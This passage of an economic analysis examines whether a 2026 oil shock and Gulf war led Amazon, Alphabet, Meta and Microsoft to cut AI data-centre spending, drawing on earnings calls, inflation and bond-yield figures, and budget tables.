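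Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to equipment (Fortune, 2026). Banks, payment companies and delivery apps in the region lost services. Amazon expected the recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March. Amazon did not confirm whether its buildings had been hit this time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), but it again asked customers to move their work to other regions. Reuters had reported that the first UAE strike was the earliest known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

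These attacks interrupted services and destroyed equipment, but they would not have lowered Amazon's capital spending much. Amazon has to replace any destroyed equipment it still needs, and replacements count as capital spending. Customers who moved also needed servers in other regions, where capacity was already short.

It is less clear how much the war delayed new projects in the Gulf. Companies have reasons to wait, such as insurance costs and the safety of construction workers, but the region is a small part of their plans. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would spend $7.9 billion in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, including running costs. That is about $2 billion a year, less than 2% of the lowest estimate of Microsoft's 2026 capex, so postponing all of it would barely have changed the total.

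A delay in the Gulf would also be weak evidence for Otto's warning, which was about expensive energy. A company that avoids building within range of Iranian drones would avoid it even if oil were cheap.

### Gulf investors

Gulf governments also invest in AI through their wealth funds. The four companies do not depend on this money directly, because they pay for their data centres mainly with their own cash and borrowing, but some of their customers and landlords do. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent large amounts of computing capacity. An investment group that includes MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American landlord, for $40 billion. Kuwait's wealth fund also backs the group.

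The war affected these governments' incomes very differently. In April, Brent was 65% more expensive than in February and Saudi Arabia was producing 29% less oil, so its output was worth about 17% more than before the war. Kuwait had lost 80% of its production, so the value of its output fell by two-thirds. These figures are rough because both countries use some of their oil at home. In August, attacks halved Saudi Arabia's exports from the Red Sea.

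Qatar lost oil and gas sales, and QatarEnergy estimated that the damage at Ras Laffan alone would cost it $20 billion a year in revenue. Qatar's wealth fund is another investor in Anthropic.

A wealth fund with large savings can keep investing when its government's income falls, but the government might ask it for money to repair ports and gas plants. Kuwait and Qatar had the strongest reasons to do so, but it is unclear whether either cut its AI investments. If they did, AI developers that spend more than they earn would be most at risk. The four companies would be affected later, if those developers rented less computing capacity than planned.

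## Growth, inflation and the cost of borrowing

Expensive oil can hurt a technology company even if its electricity bill does not change. Its customers have less money left after buying fuel, and its lenders want more interest when inflation rises. Otto was mainly worried about these wider economic effects.

American consumers kept spending in 2026, and growth sped up in the third quarter. But inflation rose from 2.4% in February to about 4% in October, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5%. The four companies also needed more outside money, mostly because of their own AI spending.

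### How costly fuel reaches a technology company

Otto told Swift that a 30% jump in energy prices would hurt consumers and companies. The result would be a fall in demand. A household that spends $50 more a month on gasoline has $50 less for everything else. Shops and restaurants then sell less, and many of them cut their advertising, because they can cancel a campaign much faster than a lease. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Amazon would lose retail sales, and its cloud division and Microsoft's would sell less if businesses put off new computing projects.

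Oil can also affect the companies through interest rates. Expensive fuel raises inflation, and central banks usually respond to high inflation by raising interest rates. Bond investors then want a higher return too. A company that borrows to build a data centre pays more interest, and one that uses its own cash gives up more by not investing it elsewhere.

Higher rates also make future profits worth less today. If money earns 5% a year, $95.24 grows to $100 in a year, so a promise of $100 next year is worth $95.24 now. More generally:

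value today = future payment ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

The ten-year US government bond yielded about 4.2% at the start of 2026. On 1 December it yielded 4.979%, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). A rise from 4.2% to 5% has these effects on the value of a $100 payment:

| When the $100 arrives | Value today at 4.2% | Value today at 5% | Change |
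|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $95.97 | $95.24 | −0.8% |
| In 5 years | $81.41 | $78.35 | −3.8% |
| In 10 years | $66.27 | $61.39 | −7.4% |
| In 20 years | $43.92 | $37.69 | −14.2% |

Companies discount future profits at rates above government bond yields because a data centre is a riskier investment, but higher interest rates still reduce the value of distant profits the most. Servers have to recover their cost within about six years. A rise in interest rates therefore hurts share prices, which depend on profits decades away, more than it weakens the case for buying another server.

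If investors wanted a return 0.8 percentage points higher, the yearly cost of a new data centre would rise by about as much as it would if electricity prices rose 30%. Epoch AI's cost figures for a one-gigawatt site imply that investors want a return of nearly 12% a year. The higher return would add about $0.22 billion to the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion, and the higher electricity price would add $0.18 billion.

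### American consumers kept spending

By May, higher gasoline and diesel prices had cost American households over $40 billion, or more than $300 each, according to Brown University's Costs of War project. In October gasoline cost 37% more than a year earlier.

The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and consumer spending accounted for most of the growth (Rugaber, 2026, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*). Unemployment was 4.1%. On 28 October the Federal Reserve said that "domestic spending has been resilient" and that capital investment was robust (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

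Oil was cheaper in July and August than in April, however, so the third quarter was not the hardest test. The economy grew 2.2% in the second quarter. That pattern is what one would expect if expensive oil slowed growth in the spring and cheaper oil helped it in the summer, although two quarters are too few to be sure. Oil was at its most expensive of the year in October, so fourth-quarter growth will be a better test.

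Chris Butler, who runs an artificial Christmas tree company in New Jersey, told Rugaber that high gasoline prices were hurting his customers' discretionary spending. Most now spend $200 or less on a tree, compared with $300 to $400 during the pandemic. But many households had more cash than usual during the pandemic, so gasoline prices explain only part of the difference.

AI spending helped keep the economy growing. In July the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3% for 2026 and said that demand from AI was offsetting the oil shock. This makes the first steps of Otto's argument harder to test on their own. If the four companies had cut their budgets in the spring, the economy would have been weaker, and the cuts might then have looked like a sensible response to that weakness.

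Company earnings also beat forecasts more often than usual. By 27 October, 30% of S&P 500 companies had reported third-quarter results, and 78% of those had earned more per share than analysts expected. The average at that point in the reporting season is 65%, according to Bank of America figures in *Tech bulls are barely winning their fight against the oil bears* (Edwards, 2026). Otto had worried that analysts' forecasts did not yet include the cost of energy. By October, the forecasts had either come to include it or been too low for other reasons.

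Cloud computing had extra protection because customers were waiting for capacity, so weaker demand would shorten the queue before it reduced sales. In October, on an earnings call quoted by Fitzgerald, Amazon said that AWS could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. AWS grew by 28% in the third quarter of 2022, when Amazon blamed inflation and energy costs for slower sales. Amazon has an interest in sounding confident, but it would be unlikely to make such a forecast if it saw customers cutting back.

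Microsoft's cash flow also held up. It generated almost $183 billion from its operations in the year to June 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Microsoft had reported $136 billion for the previous year. Only the last four months of the later year fell during the war, so a small loss of business might not show in the total, but a large one probably would.

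### Inflation followed the price of oil

American consumer prices rose by 0.17% in January and 0.87% in March, the first full month of the war. They fell by 0.42% in June, when the strait briefly reopened, and rose by 0.65% in September, when attackers hit the Saudi pipeline. These figures are from Brown (2026), *Price pressures persisted in October*. Few causes other than energy prices could have made consumer prices rise, fall and rise again in those months.

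Yearly inflation was 2.4% in February, 3.4% in July and August, and 3.7% in September. There is no official rate for October 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data for October 2025. Brown estimates the rate at 4%, assuming that prices in October 2025 were halfway between those of September and November.

The yearly inflation rate rose by 1.3 percentage points from February to September, and gasoline alone explains most of that increase. Gasoline cost 34.2% more in September than a year earlier (Pringle, 2026, *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady*). It makes up roughly 3% of the consumer price index, so it added about 1 percentage point to inflation.

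The AI boom raised prices too. Computers had been getting cheaper for years, but their prices rose by nearly 10% in the year to September because chips cost more. Computers make up well under 1% of the index, so this added less than 0.1 percentage points to inflation. Data centres also contributed to higher electricity prices, which rose by 0.9% in October, the most since April. This effect is harder to measure, but it was almost certainly smaller than that of gasoline.

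By autumn, higher fuel costs were pushing up other prices. Air fares and delivery charges jumped, and restaurants and grocery stores faced higher shipping costs. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose from 2.6% in September to about 2.8% in October. Core inflation matters more for interest rates because it tends to last longer than a rise in gasoline prices.

### What the Federal Reserve did

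The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, kept its main interest rate between 3.5% and 3.75% for the first half of the year, even though inflation was above its 2% target. On 16 September it raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%, and on 28 October it left the rate unchanged.

Central banks often "look through" an oil shock, meaning they do not raise rates in response. Higher rates cannot produce more oil, and oil stops adding to inflation once its price stops rising. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the Fed to take this approach. The risk is that companies pass on their fuel costs and workers ask for higher wages, so that other prices keep rising after the oil price has stopped. Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh said the September rate increase was meant to prevent this, according to Pringle.

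Other officials wanted to do more. Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted for another quarter point in October. On 10 November governor Christopher Waller said the Fed should consider a half-point rise in December if core prices had gone up by at least 0.3% in October. Hours later, the Labor Department reported an increase of exactly 0.3%. But oil prices fell during November, and by 1 December traders saw only a 6% chance of a half-point rise and considered a quarter-point rise on 9 December practically certain.

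Otto's Houston note included a forecast by S&P Global Market Intelligence, the division she works for, of no rate rises in the first half of 2026 and two in the second. The forecast will have been exactly right if the Fed raises rates on 9 December. Rates have roughly followed it, and the four companies still raised their budgets.

Higher rates did more harm to homebuyers. The average 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.4% in October, a three-year high, and the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that 5 million more Americans had become unable to afford a home since the start of the year. Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*, adds that higher rates would not easily restrain the AI build-out. A company that expects a server to earn back its cost in a few years can pay an extra percentage point of interest and still make a profit, while a family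 with a fixed income has to give up the house when the monthly payment rises too far.

### Long-term bond yields

Companies often borrow for ten years or more, so long-term bond yields affect them more directly than the Fed's rate does. On 15 September the ten-year government yield reached 5.04%, its highest since July 2007, according to Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026). Brent's spot price reached $131 the same day.

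The yield climbed back to such levels on 28 September, when talks between the United States and Iran were going badly, according to *Bond selloff deepens on oil fears* (Ruberry, 2026). It may have risen further in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Reaches a 24-Year High* (2026) repeats a social media post in which Kalshi, a prediction market, said the yield on 7 October was the highest since 2002.

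Oil clearly moved bond prices in those weeks, but it was not the only cause of high yields. Xinhua also lists US government spending and the expectation of more rate rises by the Fed. Brent futures had fallen below $95 by 1 December, but the ten-year yield was only 0.06 percentage points lower than on 15 September. This may be partly because oil's effect on inflation takes time to fade. Traders still expected the Fed to raise rates by about 0.75 percentage points by the middle of 2027.

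The AI build-out may also have raised yields, because large companies that borrow more compete with everyone else for investors' money. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the technology companies' borrowing could make capital more expensive for other businesses. The technology companies would face higher borrowing costs too. Nobody has a good way to divide the 0.8-point rise in yields between oil, government debt and AI, so the safest approach is to work out how much the rise would matter if oil had caused all of it.

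### Why the four companies needed more outside money

A company with plenty of free cash flow can pay for its data centres without borrowing, so it can mostly ignore bond yields. The four companies were in this position for years. Their combined free cash flow was $209.1 billion in the 12 months to September 2025. In the following 12 months it fell 70% to $62.4 billion, according to Fitzgerald.

More than half of the drop in the four companies' free cash flow came in one quarter. The 12-month total was still $150.6 billion in June, but it fell by $88 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because the companies had that much less free cash flow than in the same quarter a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in.

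Higher capital spending can explain the whole $88 billion fall in free cash flow. Capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, about $96 billion more than a year earlier, so operating cash flow must have risen slightly. This calculation is rough because some of the capital spending consists of finance leases, which do not use up cash in the same way. But it makes a slump in advertising or cloud revenue unlikely.

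Alphabet similarly attributed its negative free cash flow mainly to capital spending. It also cited a European Commission fine and the cost of building up stock for sales of its own AI chips, but not energy or the war.

Even on generous assumptions, oil's effect on interest rates added little to the companies' costs. Their yearly free cash flow fell by $147 billion. If they had borrowed that entire amount, and oil had caused the whole rise in bond yields, they would have paid about $1.2 billion more in interest a year, less than 1% of the fall in free cash flow.

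The companies had also started to borrow heavily before the war. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Amazon sold $15 billion the following month. On 13 March 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that capital spending was growing faster than revenue at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft and was pushing them towards debt. The war was then two weeks old, and the companies had made their spending plans in January and February.

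Microsoft is still the least dependent on lenders. It was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the third quarter, and it made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its last fiscal year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, acknowledged in October that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but told investors, "We can fund this plan."

Long-term contracts would make it harder for the companies to cut back if borrowing became much more expensive. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including chips, other equipment and energy. That is more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, although the payments are spread over several years and Alphabet could probably renegotiate some of them.

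### Meta's $95 billion share offering

On 26 October Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion for AI infrastructure by selling shares, the largest such plan in its history, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*. A company pays no interest on money it raises this way, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter.

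Little of the $95 billion will arrive soon. IANS's *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026) describes three parts:

| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares that later convert into common shares | $12.5 billion | when the sale closes |
| Common shares, through forward sales | $22.5 billion | later, when the contracts settle |
| New Class C shares | $60 billion | not before 2027, if the sale goes ahead |

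In a forward sale, banks typically borrow shares and sell them to investors straight away. The company delivers new shares to the banks later and receives its money then. This lets Meta secure a buyer now for shares it will issue when it needs the cash.

*Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the Class C shares carry no votes, so selling them would not weaken the control of existing voting shareholders. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom said they might buy a combined $5 billion of the common shares. They sell AI chips, so some of their money could come back to them as orders from Meta.

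Brent reached $117 a barrel around the time Meta announced its share sale, and high bond yields may have made selling shares look more attractive than borrowing. But oil prices do not explain why Meta needed so much money. It planned to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. That increase of at least $62.8 billion is nearly twice the $35 billion of shares it put on sale in October.

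Meta is also using outside money, less visibly, to fund data centres in Louisiana and Texas. It will pay only 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, according to Fitzgerald, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. This reduces the money it needs now in exchange for years of rent.

### Smaller firms that rent out AI computing

Interest rates matter much more to "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. They have no advertising or software business to pay for their data centres, so they borrow most of the money.

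Suppose a neocloud has borrowed $30 billion of the $38 billion it costs to build a one-gigawatt site. If its interest rate rises by 0.8 percentage points, it pays $240 million more a year once it has refinanced its debt. With the profit margin that AWS had in 2022, the site would earn about $2 billion a year before interest, and the extra interest would take 12% of that. With a margin of 5%, the extra interest would take more than 80% of the site's earnings before interest.

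Some neoclouds were already finding it hard to borrow by late October, according to Alex Altmann, a strategist at Barclays. He said on a Bloomberg podcast that investors were in a "denial phase" about this. In a Barclays survey, 60% of investors considered AI financing a problem, but he said that most still wanted to own AI shares. *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the podcast.

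This is one strategist's view, and many of his figures were his own estimates, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The warning is slightly more believable because Barclays was helping Anthropic sell shares to the public at the time, which gave the bank a reason to sound optimistic about AI.

Higher oil prices probably made the neoclouds' problems worse by adding to inflation and bond yields. But lenders also charge extra for the risk of default, and that charge depends mostly on how much debt a neocloud has and whether its customers will keep paying. A neocloud with too much debt would have trouble borrowing even if oil cost $70 a barrel.

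Trouble at these firms could raise or lower the four companies' spending. If a neocloud cannot pay for a new data centre, some of its customers will try to rent capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet instead, which gives those companies a reason to build more. But Microsoft also rents capacity from other firms, and a supplier that cannot borrow may deliver late or not at all.

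## What the four companies did with their 2026 budgets

None of the four companies cut its building plans in its April or July results, the two sets Otto had named. Their combined planned spending for 2026 rose from about $640 billion at the start of the year to as much as $725 billion in April, and was $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft made the only real reduction, moving about $5 billion of spending into 2027 because some of its suppliers were late.

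The companies' construction plans grew less than their budgets. About half of the extra money went to parts that had become more expensive, mainly memory chips.

| Company | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
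| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | about $190 billion | about $175 billion | about $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The first total depends on Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, so the comparison is cleaner without Microsoft. In the winter, the other three companies planned to spend $490 billion to $520 billion in 2026. In October, they planned to spend $550 billion to $570 billion, an increase of 11% at the midpoint.

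### The April results

All four companies reported on 29 April, when Brent stood at $118 a barrel, over $45 more than before the war. If expensive oil was going to make them cut their spending plans, it would probably have shown in those reports.

Meta raised both ends of its spending range by $10 billion. Microsoft announced $190 billion, while analysts had expected $152 billion on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Amazon CEO Andy Jassy told analysts that the company's capital plan was "largely the same", according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

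Alphabet raised its range by $5 billion without expanding its existing plans. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said the new range included investment related to Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres that Alphabet finished buying in March. Alphabet had agreed to the purchase in December 2025, so the war did not prompt it.

Only Meta and Alphabet raised existing guidance that evening. News reports also counted an increase from Microsoft, which had given no earlier figure of its own. The widely quoted total of $725 billion, which Tom's Hardware took from the Financial Times, uses the top of each range. Using the low ends instead gives $695 billion, still well above the winter plans.

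The July results were an easier test because oil was much cheaper by then. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 budget, Alphabet added $15 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft's figure fell by $15 billion.

### Microsoft's three figures

Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, which suggests it was gradually losing confidence. All three figures cover calendar 2026, so the company's unusual fiscal year does not explain the difference.

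The July change was a matter of accounting. Microsoft (2026) had raised the assumed useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, which affects how it classifies the buildings it rents. Accountants generally treat a lease as a finance lease, which counts as capex, if it covers most of the building's useful life, commonly 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year useful life but only 60% of a 25-year one. In the latter case it is an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex.

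Microsoft still gets the same building and pays the same rent. Hood told analysts that, apart from this change, the company's expectations for the year had stayed the same.

The October change reflected a real delay in spending, because some of the computing capacity that Microsoft rents from other firms arrived late. Capital spending in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, below the more than $50 billion Hood had expected in July. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she then lowered the calendar-year figure by $5 billion and said the missing deliveries had shifted to the first half of 2027.

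| Month | Figure for calendar 2026 | Reason for the change | On April's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about $190 billion | | $190 billion |
| July | about $175 billion | some leases no longer count as capex | $190 billion |
| October | about $170 billion | rented capacity arrived late | about $185 billion |

On a constant definition, Microsoft's plan shrank by less than 3%. This is a postponement of the kind Otto described in her Houston note, but her explanation does not fit well. Hood said that customers still wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply, so the company would have taken the deliveries if they had come. She did not explain the delays in her prepared remarks. Expensive energy or trouble with borrowing may have held up one of the suppliers, but large construction projects often run late without either.

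Over the winter, outside estimates of Microsoft's capital spending for 2026 ranged from $105 billion to $150 billion. According to the transcripts, it spent about $145 billion, including finance leases, in the fiscal year to June 2026. The higher estimates were close to that figure, but even they were too low for the calendar year.

### How much of the increase bought more capacity

Microsoft (2026) expected higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion it announced in April. Without the increases, the same equipment and buildings would have cost about $165 billion. Roughly two-thirds of its spending goes on processors and other short-lived equipment. If the price increases applied only to this equipment, Microsoft was paying about 25% more for it.

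Meta explained its April increase in a similar way. WTOP (2026) reported that Meta expected to pay more for components and, "to a lesser extent", for data centres. The data centre money was for capacity Meta would need in later years, according to Gerut (2026). S&P Global (2026) put a faster AI build-out ahead of component costs, but Meta's wording suggests that more than half of the $10 billion was for higher prices.

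Amazon is the clearest case of a company paying more for the same build-out. In July, Jassy attributed the whole 10% increase in its 2026 budget, from $200 billion to $220 billion, to memory costs, according to Fortune (2026). He also said Amazon was still on schedule with its existing plan to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026).

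Alphabet's $15 billion increase in July is harder to divide between more equipment and higher prices. The company was using capacity from other firms, including SpaceX, to serve large customers, even though this was expensive in the short term, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Alphabet probably both wanted more equipment of its own and had to pay more for each piece.

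Between the winter and October, the four companies' spending plans rose by about $105 billion, excluding Microsoft's accounting change and late deliveries. Higher prices explain about half of that increase, or roughly $50 billion, which consists of Amazon's $20 billion, Microsoft's $25 billion and just over half of Meta's April increase. The share is uncertain because it depends on Fitzgerald's January estimate for Microsoft. If Microsoft was already planning to spend more than that, the real increase was smaller and prices explain more of it.

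The war probably had little effect on memory prices. Jassy said in April that in the second half of 2025, months before the first strike on Iran, Amazon expected the increases, and he attributed them to a shortage of capacity at the chipmakers.

Rising prices also make a budget a poor guide to whether a company is cutting back. Suppose a company plans to buy 100 servers at $1 million each, but the price rises by 20% and it buys only 90. It spends $108 million, which is 8% more than it planned, for 10% fewer servers. Rising prices could have masked a cut caused by energy costs in the 2026 figures in the same way.

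Figures for physical capacity make this unlikely, at least for Microsoft and Amazon, the two companies that gave them. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the first two quarters and said in July that it was still on track to roughly double its total in two years. It opened 24 more data centres in the third quarter. Amazon had also kept to its schedule.

On the evening of the April results, Otto said that memory and other components had become very expensive and that companies were willing to pay the higher prices (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). The article does not mention oil in connection with her remarks, and she may well have stood by her warning. But her observation counts against it, because Microsoft alone absorbed $25 billion in higher component prices, while a 30% rise in power prices would add roughly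 $3 billion a year at all the data centres $635 billion could build.

### What they had spent by October

Actual spending is better evidence than guidance. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second and 84% more than a year earlier. That brought the total for the first nine months to over $515 billion, far more than they spent in all of 2025.

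| Company | July–September | January–September | Left for October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $179 billion | about $41 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $132.0 billion | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $118.1 billion | about $52 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $85.8 billion | $49–59 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | about $515 billion | $205–225 billion |

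The last column is the October guidance minus what each company had already spent. Alphabet and Meta have to spend much faster to reach even the bottom of their ranges. Either could fall short if equipment arrives late, as happened to Microsoft, and such a shortfall would be weak evidence about energy's effect on spending.

Amazon, by contrast, has only $41 billion left of its $220 billion target by Fitzgerald's figures. The real amount is probably somewhat higher, because those figures include finance leases and the target doesn't. Even so, Amazon will either spend much less than it did in the third quarter or exceed the target.

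### What the companies told investors about energy

If energy costs had been threatening the budgets, the quarterly calls would have been the obvious place to warn shareholders, as Hood did in October 2022.

She did not mention energy prices in her prepared remarks in April, July or October 2026. No analyst asked about them on the April or July calls. In July, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how rising costs would affect Microsoft's profit margins, but he meant component costs.

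Ashkenazi mentioned energy once on Alphabet's April call. She said heavy investment would keep putting pressure on profits through depreciation and the costs of running data centres, "such as energy". She had given nearly the same warning in February, before the war. She attributed the pressure to the growing number of data centres, which will use more electricity even if its price stays the same.

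Amazon discussed fuel more than the other three companies did. Olsavsky told analysts in April that Amazon's second-quarter forecast included higher transport costs because of fuel inflation. A new surcharge on merchants who use its warehouses and delivery network would cover part of the cost. Expensive diesel predictably raises costs for a company with a huge delivery fleet, and this increase had nothing to do with AI. It was also manageable. Amazon's operating profit for the quarter was $27.5 billion, above its forecast of $20 billion to $24 billion, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

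On its April call, Meta blamed a dip in users on wartime internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. It also said it had raised its budget partly because of growing competition to secure land, power and skilled workers, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its forecast for total expenses because of $2.4 billion in legal charges, and its results release did not mention energy.

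Companies leave out many costs too small to interest shareholders, so their silence about energy is weak evidence by itself. But a company cutting tens of billions of dollars from its plans because of energy would have had to say so.

### Orders, leases and customers waiting

The companies may have wanted to cut spending but been unable to do so in time, since Otto's warning gave them very little notice. By the end of April they had finished a quarter in which they spent about $133 billion, and they had already ordered much of what they would receive over the summer.

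At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, on top of $152 billion in leases and other obligations. The commitments include purchases other than capital equipment, and they were probably smaller in March, when Otto gave her warning. Still, a company with contracts on this scale cannot stop spending quickly without paying suppliers for things it no longer wants.

Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon also had to deliver on contracts that customers had already signed. The value of this undelivered work, called the backlog, was $627 billion for Microsoft, $462 billion for Google Cloud and $364 billion for Amazon at the end of March. The total, nearly $1.5 trillion, was about twice what the four companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. By July, Amazon's backlog had grown to $496 billion.

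Microsoft expected to earn about a quarter of its backlog of contracted revenue within 12 months, and Alphabet expected to earn just over half of Google Cloud's within two years. If they had stopped buying servers in the spring, they would have had to deliver some of the contracted services late and wait longer for the revenue.

The backlogs are less secure than they look because a few AI developers account for a large part of them. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% in the year to June, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. These growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $215 billion of the total, or almost a third. OpenAI can pay that only if its sales keep growing or investors keep funding it. If OpenAI ran into financial trouble, Microsoft would have a much stronger reason to cut its budget than oil prices give it.

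A temporary oil shock is also a bad reason to cut spending because the revenue comes much later. Jassy said that Amazon typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips six to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. A cut in April 2026 would therefore have reduced its revenue between late 2026 and the spring of 2028. In May, the EIA expected oil to be cheaper in 2027 than in 2026. If that forecast was right, a company that cut spending because of high oil prices would lose sales after prices had fallen.

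A cloud company that cut its orders for scarce chips might also have lost its share to a competitor and been unable to get it back. Jassy said memory makers were serving their largest customers first. He saw this as an advantage for Amazon, because smaller companies that couldn't get parts were moving to its cloud. He called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", which suggests he wasn't looking for projects to cancel.

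### Room to cut

Hood says Microsoft can still adjust its spending. When Moerdler asked in July how the company would protect itself if the industry built too much, she said most of its spending was on processors, which it could order at fairly short notice. If demand weakened, Microsoft would "just slow down" those purchases. She said it could also change the timing of many construction projects, or finish a building and fill it with servers later.

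The figures support Microsoft's finance chief, though she has good reason to reassure nervous shareholders. More than $30 billion, about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter, went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The executives had at least thought about how to stop spending. Nadella said everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

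Meta has done it. In October 2022 it told investors that it would spend $34 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2023. It then lowered the range three times:

| Date of guidance | Meta's planned capex for 2023 |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39 billion |
| November 2022 | $34–37 billion |
| February 2023 | $30–33 billion |
| July 2023 | $27–30 billion |

Meta ended up spending about $28 billion. The midpoint of its spending range had fallen by 14% in a little over three months, well within the two quarters that Otto allowed. A 14% cut would have taken about $90 billion off the four companies' 2026 plans.

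Meta's reasons were different. Its advertising revenue was falling, its share price had dropped by about two-thirds in a year, and investors were angry about its spending on virtual reality. It had also redesigned its data centres to make them cheaper. Part of the later reduction came from projects and equipment that were delayed until 2024. Energy prices were high at the time, but Meta did not list them among its main reasons.

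Meta could also cut more easily because it did not rent out computing capacity, so no outside customers were waiting for the servers it decided not to buy. Amazon followed the same pattern in 2022, when it cut spending on warehouses it no longer needed but not on its cloud division.

So the companies could have made a substantial cut by July 2026 despite their contracts. It would have been expensive, and they would have done it only if they expected much weaker demand. In the spring they expected the opposite. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. Microsoft expected to be short of capacity at least until the end of the year, and Jassy said in July that even $220 billion would not buy Amazon enough capacity.

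Meta is the most telling case in 2026 too, because it was the most likely of the four to use expensive energy as a reason to pull back. It had no backlog of cloud contracts comparable to those of the other three, it had cut quickly before, and its investors were again uneasy about its spending. Even so, it raised the bottom of its spending range in April, July and October.

### Plans for 2027

Alphabet first told investors on 29 April that its capital spending would "significantly increase" in 2027, without waiting to see whether oil would get cheaper. It repeated the forecast in a presentation to investors, noting that it had spent about $31 billion in 2022, a sixth of its 2026 plan (Alphabet, 2026). It kept to the forecast in October, when Brent's spot price averaged $124.

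Amazon said in October that it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate between January and June, partly because of the late deliveries. It also cited higher memory and storage costs, so some of the 2027 increase will again reflect higher prices.

None of these three companies has given a figure for all of 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion that year, about 37% more than they plan to spend in 2026. That is a guess based on a few adjectives, and the companies could change their plans, as Meta did between October 2022 and February 2023.

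Higher spending in 2027 would also be consistent with the postponement Otto suggested in her note from Houston, but the postponed money should then be missing from 2026. So far, only $5 billion of more than $720 billion is missing, all of it Microsoft's.

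## How stock markets responded to oil and to AI spending

Share prices fell in 2026 without the spending cut that Otto expected to bring them down. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed at a record on 6 October, in the month when oil was most expensive. By 20 November, oil was much cheaper and the index had fallen by almost 12%. Investors were selling shares linked to AI, mostly because they doubted that the spending would pay off.

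### How four companies can move an index

The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, the total price of its shares. At the end of 2025, the four companies made up roughly 18% of the index, and Nvidia another 8% or so. If the four companies' shares fall by 10% and nothing else changes, the index falls by about 1.8%.

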